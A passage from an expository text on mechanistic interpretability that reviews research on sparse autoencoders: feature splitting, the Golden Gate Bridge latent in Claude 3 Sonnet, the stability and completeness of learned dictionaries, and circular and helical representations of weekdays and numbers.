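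An automated test covered more latents. The language model Claude wrote a description of each one, and a language model then used the description to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This smaller gap partly reflects the quality of the descriptions, whose reliability is a separate question.

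To measure how much of the MLP's contribution the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

### Feature splitting

The size of a dictionary affects what its latents represent. A dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data using letters, digits and a few other characters. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

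One of the three latents responded mostly to letters in base64 strings and another mostly to digits. This distinction helps with prediction because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Probably nobody would have thought to train a probe for this variable, though it is easy to understand once found.

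One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The model may have separate features for "the" and physics, and the penalty may have favoured a latent for the combination, as it favoured d₃. Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility, but suspect that the model does encode some of these combinations. If it represented "the" and physics separately, its scores for the next token would be the sum of one set for words that follow "the" and another for words common in physics. A feature for the combination could single out the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts, making the model's predictions sharper.

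"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a large enough dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, but it acknowledges that there may be no correct number of features. As the dictionary grows, latents can merge as well as split, so they don't form a neat hierarchy.

Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. A San Francisco latent in a dictionary of about 1 million latents became two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The larger dictionaries also contained earthquake latents, which had no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

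They estimated how large a dictionary must be to include a given concept. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for the concept if the concept's frequency in the text exceeded about 1/N, where N is the number of latents that were ever active. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion active latents.

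A concept without its own latent may still be present in the activations. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough. Several latents can also specify a concept together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would specify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues mention the Othello debate as a case where dictionary learning would have avoided the assumption that the model represents discs as black or white. But the method isn't guaranteed to find the right variables. They also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, whose sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model.

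### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. Until they did this, it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Nearly two-thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

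One of these latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all its strongest responses were to mentions of the bridge, while some weaker ones were to other bridges and tourist attractions. It was also the most active latent, on average, for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge as well, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

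Holding this latent at ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the company put a version of the model online for 24 hours with this latent turned up. It would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and would tell a story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge when asked for a love story.

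These replies show that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the latent, since ordinary text never gives it such a high value. Large edits can work through paths that are usually inactive, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues.

A latent for addition provides more specific evidence. It responded to the names of functions in code that add two numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers increased its activation while the model was reading a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. This edit also pushed the latent beyond its normal range, but its effect was more precise than a change of topic.

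We learn more about ordinary processing by removing a latent that is already active. The researchers gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two latents with the greatest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

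Templeton and colleagues also compared a few latents with directions they built by subtracting the activations for negative labelled examples from those for positive ones. They couldn't interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But this test used very few examples, and some later results favour the simpler method. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers tried to control the language of a model's answers. Directions computed directly from activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a method using an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's earlier steering experiments as qualitative.

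### Released dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers couldn't examine its activations. They can do so with open models, for which other groups have since released dictionaries. The research group EleutherAI released one for SmolLM2, a small open language model. It has 36,864 latents for each layer's MLP, 64 times the width of the model's residual stream. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports that recent dictionaries usually have between hundreds of thousands and millions of latents.

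At these sizes, people can't inspect every latent. For each latent at one layer of SmolLM2, Marcílio-Jr and Eler collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly and had a language model write a short description from them. They arranged the descriptions on a map that users can explore from broad groups down to single latents. Among the latents for punctuation, they found a rare one that responded to dashes and list markers. The map groups latents by the similarity of their descriptions, so it can reproduce mistakes in them.

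### TopK, JumpReLU and nested dictionaries

Later designs change how an SAE selects its active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't need the absolute-value penalty, so it avoids the resulting shrinkage. In the example with (3, 4), an exact reconstruction with K = 1 would have to use d₃ alone, while with K = 2 both (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) would give zero loss.

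The choice of K can greatly affect how many features a TopK SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data made from 128 known features, in which the SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. The BatchTopK variant limits the total number of active latents across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others.

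JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, the bias that removed the false readings also lowered the true one. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 instead, the false readings would disappear and the true one would stay at 1.00.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, address feature splitting. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and successively larger groups that include them to do the same, up to the full dictionary. The small groups therefore have to cover broad concepts, and the later latents can add detail. A latent for base64 could then remain alongside more specific ones for letters and digits. Researchers choose the group sizes, so the levels of detail depend partly on that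 choice.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input to a component, usually an MLP, and learns to predict that component's output. Each latent has an encoder vector that determines when it responds and a decoder direction that it adds to the output. Researchers can therefore describe a step of computation as a set of sparse rules, such as "if the text mentions this bridge, make words about San Francisco more likely". The rules describe the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP, so researchers still have to check that the MLP works the same way.

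A feature may also be spread over several layers. Templeton and colleagues believe this is common in large models, and a dictionary for one layer would find only part of such a feature. A crosscoder learns one set of latents shared across several layers. Each latent has one value per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer, so it can represent a feature that persists through the model while its direction changes.

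Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the activations of two models processing the same text, such as a model before and after further training. If a latent's decoder vector is large for one model and near zero for the other, the latent may represent something that only the first model encodes.

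## Whether dictionary latents are the model's own units

Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge, which is good evidence about one direction. It is a much larger claim that a dictionary lists the variables the model computes with, in the way that `mother` and `parent` are the vocabulary of the rule base. For that, five conditions would have to hold:

1. *Stability.* Training the dictionary again from other random starting weights gives the same latents.
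2. *Completeness.* Every feature of the model has a latent.
3. *Atomicity.* No latent combines several features.
4. *Absence without training.* The method doesn't find the same latents in a network with random weights.
5. *Use.* The model's output depends on the variables that the latents encode.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The last two conditions are the same ones that any variable had to meet in the argument about learned variables, applied here to latents.

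### Two runs, two dictionaries

If the model's features determined the dictionary, its starting weights could affect only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

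The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had 131,000 latents each and shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine between the two was 0.27. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. The overlap grew with longer training but shrank with larger dictionaries. The second result counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a large enough dictionary would recover an ideal set of features.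 Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features a model uses.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reply that much higher consistency is possible. They also pair the latents of two dictionaries, but report the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M's residual stream, the average was about 0.80, and 83% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58.

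These figures are compatible with the earlier ones, because Song and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors, used dictionaries half the size, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. A carefully tuned dictionary of moderate size can evidently be fairly stable, while a very large one may share less than a third of its latents with one from another run. The two groups do disagree about design. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues, who tuned each design separately, found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable.

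Stability also varies within a dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms and contribute little individually. Together, however, the unstable latents span subspaces that recur from run to run. Similarly, the designers who described Colin with e₁ and e₂ or with p and q chose different directions in the same plane.

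### When a true dictionary can be recovered

An overcomplete set allows many decompositions of one activation, but Song and colleagues cite a theorem by Hillar and Sommer showing that a dictionary can still be uniquely determined under certain conditions. A dictionary satisfies the *spark condition* at sparsity k if no two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same activation. The directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) satisfy it for k = 1, because no two of them are parallel. They fail it for k = 2, because 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ both equal (3, 4). By the theorem, if two dictionaries satisfy the condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations using at most k latents for each, they are the same apart from the order and scaling of their latents.

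Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody can check whether the activations are varied enough. The set in the theorem has k·C(m, k)² members, where m is the number of latents, k is the number active, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. The set has 940,800 members for 16 latents with 3 active, and more than 10¹³⁰ for 16,384 latents with 20 active.

Much less data can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues built a synthetic problem with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs on 50,000 examples. The TopK SAEs found directions with an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. Standard SAEs averaged 0.63, about what random directions would average in so few dimensions.

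The same experiments show that dictionaries from different runs can differ even when each closely matches the true directions. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 between latents and true directions, but only 0.77 between latents from different runs. Several latents matched the same direction well, and runs differed in which of them they learned. With 80 latents for 800 directions, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60, respectively.

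A theory of recovery must also explain why a network's activations would be sums of meaningful directions. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines identifiability theory with compressed sensing. According to identifiability theory, networks trained for classification recover the hidden features of their data up to a linear mixing, much as Liu and colleagues found for a language model's final vector. Compressed sensing gives the conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing. Both steps depend on assumptions about the data, and neither guarantees that training an SAE will find the right dictionary.

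Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the directions used to generate their data. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 can combine to approximate a given activation, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions.

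When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems true of language, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Assumptions about frequency can matter even more. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a training method that sets target activation frequencies for groups of latents. In a synthetic test, the method recovered every direction when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% of directions when they didn't. Nobody knows the true frequencies for a language model.

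### Missing latents and compound latents

To test whether a dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the addition duplicates it. They can then replace the corresponding latents in the smaller dictionary with the added latent and any closely related ones from the larger dictionary.

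Latents in the larger dictionary tended to be novel if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with the dictionary of 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Each doubling up to 12,288 latents added more novel ones, so each of these smaller dictionaries was incomplete.

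Some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, since one latent for "blue square" can replace separate latents for the colour and the shape.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe a dictionary of 49,152 latents, with about four meta-latents active per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. To test the decompositions, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly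 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE shows that latents share recognisable components, but it is weaker evidence that the model assembles its representation of Einstein from them. Prieto and colleagues found that compressing text places related words in similar directions, so the direction for a physicist could overlap with the direction for science even if the model represented Einstein as a single unit. The decompositions also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

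### Absorption and dominant latents

A dictionary can also distort a general concept when it has a latent for a special case. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ for words beginning with L and f₂ for lions, so the activation for "lion" is f₁ + f₂. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both have a value of 1 on "lion", and the penalty is 2. If the lion latent instead points along f₁ + f₂, the L latent can stay at zero on "lion". The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to √2, about 1.41.

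This is called *feature absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. Moving gradually from separate latents to full absorption keeps the reconstruction perfect and reduces the penalty at every step, so training pushes the latents toward absorption.

The resulting latent responds to most words beginning with L but not to "lion". The model may still represent the first letter of "lion" even though this latent is inactive. The Arabic-script latent that didn't respond to the prefix "al-" and the example of Einstein's capital E may both be cases of absorption.

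Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also found that average scores conceal how much of an SAE's activity comes from a few latents. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity of all latents. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity, and over 30% in some SAEs. If 4,000 latents contributed equally, ten would account for 0.25%.

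The dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the others and more likely to have near-duplicates. This has little effect on an average that weights every latent equally, but anyone who uses the dictionary to explain outputs will encounter those latents often. Making SAEs sparser may not help, because greater sparsity was associated with greater dominance in 17 of 18 groups of SAEs for GPT-2 Small.

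Zhang and Wang also show how a latent with two unrelated meanings can escape detection. If it responds only to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of test passages will probably mention neither. Their measure of dominance is also limited, because a latent can be very active and still have little influence on the model's output.

### Random networks

If a trained model's latents were easier to describe than an untrained model's, that would be evidence of learned structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which keeps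 the activations on a similar scale.

A language model described the latents, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate each latent. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. The scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The control suggests that interpretable latents can come from structure already in the inputs. In a random network with fixed embeddings, the word "lion" always enters as the same vector, and later layers carry some trace of it. Heap and colleagues note that if an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of sparse features and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same sparse features, so an SAE can still find them. The paper's experiments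 also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

If latents from a random network also pass a test, passing it is no evidence that training produced a latent. Latents from trained and random networks can still differ, and Heap and colleagues found a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers encode more abstract variables. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't increase, so their latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

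Scores also differ between trained and random networks in some settings. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference for one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the open model Gemma 2 2B, with either the encoder vectors or the decoder directions fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs.

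| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the detection test, the researchers picked the latent whose activity differed most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify new examples. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the editing test, they transferred some of the latent values for one city to another, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the country and at leaving other facts unchanged. On a test of how well descriptions of latents predict their activity, the version near its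 random starting values scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is true only if one picks the best baseline for each measure. The version that comes closest on detection, for instance, is far behind on editing, where it scores 0.55. That is a poor result, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts intact. At a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so comparisons there are not very informative.

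The version kept near its random start can also end up with directions much closer to a feature than random ones would be. If r is the starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, 0.8r + 0.6f stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The version with a fixed random decoder can learn something too, because training still adjusts its encoder, which determines when each latent is active.

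The criticism of the tests still holds despite these objections. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with a chosen feature, the editing score fell no lower than 0.68. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Reconstruction separates trained from random dictionaries better than detection or editing does. The fully trained SAEs were significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, but in only 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) likewise reports that SAEs with random decoders for an image model left more variance unexplained in every setting, even with more latents active. But the synthetic tests showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions. Korznikov and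 colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Prediction, use and discovery

A latent that tracks sentiment might help someone predict a text's sentiment or steer it, or it might encode the variable the model itself uses to make decisions. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that these are separate claims. Successful steering is only partial evidence for the last one, because an edit can work through a path that ordinary inputs don't activate.

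Counting influential latents doesn't show whether they match the model's features either. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on a model's output exceeds a fixed threshold. The trained SAE had 328. Replacing its decoder with random directions lowered the count to 225, and replacing its encoder with a random one raised it to 3,040, because almost every latent was then active.

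*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares dictionary latents with ordinary probes, the natural baseline for prediction, on many labelled datasets. Some earlier work on Gemma models had found an advantage for latents, but it compared them with probes that read only the last token. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, classifiers that pool latents over a whole text lose some of their apparent advantage once ordinary probes can also combine information from every position. They add that pooling can't explain the whole disagreement between the studies, which also differ in other ways.

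In principle, probes on latents can't outperform probes on activations when labels are plentiful, because an SAE computes its latents from the activations and loses some information. With few labels, a dictionary could still help if it had already isolated the right concept. The lack of a consistent advantage suggests that the dictionary often hasn't isolated the concept, or that a probe on the activations finds it easily anyway. Either way, the result doesn't show whether the model uses the latent.

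These comparisons also start from a concept that somebody has already labelled. The case for dictionary learning is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as with the latent for ordinary text encoded in base64. An incomplete or unstable dictionary is less of a problem here, because finding one unexpected variable is valuable even if the dictionary misses others and training with another seed would have produced different ones. Researchers can then treat the latent as a hypothesis, collect labels for it, probe for it on new data and test its effects.

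### What a failed condition rules out

The five conditions support different conclusions, so their failures have different consequences.

| Condition that fails | What no longer follows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A latent from one run is one of the model's units | The model uses a subspace that many runs recover |
| Completeness | The model lacks a concept because no latent responds to it | The latents that do exist match features |
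| Atomicity | The number of latents is the number of features | Each latent marks a real combination of features |
| Absence without training | Training produced what the latent responds to | Other latents in the same dictionary reflect training |
| Use | The latent helps to explain the output | The activations carry the information |

There is strong evidence that the dictionaries researchers have tested are not stable, complete or atomic, so none of them is the model's vocabulary. The model may have no unique set of units, or it may have one that SAEs fail to find. Synthetic tests show that the second possibility is enough to produce these failures. Korznikov and colleagues built their data from 3,200 directions, and most of their SAEs still missed nearly all of them.

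A poor dictionary also does not show that a model has learned no structure. In Othello models, linear probes recovered the board state, which Robert Aizi's SAEs mostly missed. An analysis of the addition network's weights revealed its five frequencies without a dictionary.

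## Features that are not single directions

The addition network represents each of its five frequencies as a circle in a plane. A sparse autoencoder has no circular latents, because it builds every activation from single directions. Researchers usually justify this design with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the hypothesis in 2022, and Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025.

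### Versions of the hypothesis

If the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is true, every feature a network uses is a direction, so a single feature of another shape refutes it. The weak version requires only that some features are directions. One clear case, such as the Othello model's directions for "mine" and "yours", is enough to make it true, and no feature of another shape can refute it.

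Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that the weak version should be called a hypothesis. They would replace it with claims about one feature in one model, layer and dataset. Each claim would specify how much probe error is acceptable and whether it concerns the feature's encoding or its use. The dataset can matter a great deal. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies (like "man is to woman as king is to what?") in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

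Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They distinguish three claims:

- *Subspace.* The differences within all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, which for a two-valued concept is a line.
- *Measurement.* A linear probe can read the concept.
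- *Intervention.* Adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the model's output.

The probe and the added vector need not be the same, and the angle between them depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which they coincide. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, sets out the algebra. As before, let f(x) be the final vector for context x and g(y) the output vector for token y. An invertible matrix A and a fixed vector g₀ give new vectors

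f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x)

g′(y) = A(g(y) − g₀)

whose dot product is f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g₀. The last term is the same for every token, so the model's probabilities don't depend on A. Park and colleagues use this freedom to put *causally separable* concepts, which can vary independently, at right angles. Gender and language are an example, since one can change "king" to "queen" or to the French "roi". They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product.

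This construction covers only the last layer and applies only to concepts with natural opposites, which excludes concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Some theory supports generalising between models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

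Yao and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Some papers use the word "linear" even more loosely. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) model negating a sentence as a rotation that moves its embedding along the surface of a sphere. Their predicted embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with those of the negated sentences, which they count as support for the hypothesis. But the rotation moves different starting points by different vectors, so the result doesn't support the intervention version, which requires the same vector for every starting point.

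### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be broken up into single directions. They call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and a code with a separate direction for each dog breed is an example of the second. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because a value near the maximum on one axis forces a value near zero on the other. Real activations satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to meeting each one.

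They searched for irreducible features with SAEs, in three steps.

1. Group the latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Project the results onto pairs of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and score each pair.

Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In all three, the members lay in order around a circle. The circles mostly appeared in the second and third components, while the first tracked the strength of the response, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

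GPT-2 made little use of its circular features. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. On similar questions about months, GPT-2 answered 10 of 144 correctly, compared with 125 for Mistral 7B and 143 for Llama 3 8B.

To test whether the larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the weekday to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the circle evidently held most of the information about the day that later layers used. When they placed the point at many positions inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on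 the point's angle.

If adding one vector v turned each day of the week into the next, seven additions would move the activation by 7v. They should also lead from Monday back to Monday, so v would have to be zero. This holds for any inner product, so "the next day" is a counterexample to the intervention version. The subspace version also fails, because the steps from one day to the next point in seven different directions.

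A linear probe can still pick out each day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. The strong version therefore holds if the week consists of seven yes-or-no features, but not if it is one feature with seven values. Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane. Their revised hypothesis is that an activation is a sum of a few features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace nearly at right angles to the others.

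### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers have both a size and a last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a shape that encodes both. They describe the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which combines a straight line with four circles, a generalised helix. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, and differ along the line and by 36 degrees on the circle for 100. By contrast, 27 and 28 are less than 4 degrees apart on the circle for 100 but on opposite sides of the circle for 2.

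Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix description on GPT-J, an open model that got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The right answer's score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's full activation for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The description is still incomplete, because the leading principal components of the activation did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

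The helix is also relevant to how models use their calendar circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve, as the work on modular addition would suggest. They identified the subspaces that carry the result and copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or oddly 114, in over 60% of cases and never made it name a month.

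The addition happens in layer 18, where the numerical features have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle for the answer cannot be reliably detected at that position until layers 22 to 25. Setting just 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's representation of the day at the word that names it, because a model could store the day on a circle, then convert it to a number and add. But the findings undermine the inference that a model with a circular representation also computes with it in a circular way, at least in the one model that Feucht and colleagues studied.

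### Between the weekdays

If the weekday circle is a continuous variable, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that the model represented "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) later fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they moved an activation along this curve, the model's output changed smoothly.

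Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. If σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve and c is the average activation for the day in the prompt, they replaced the activation a with

a + σ(u) − c

When they did this in layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. It changed more smoothly when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done.

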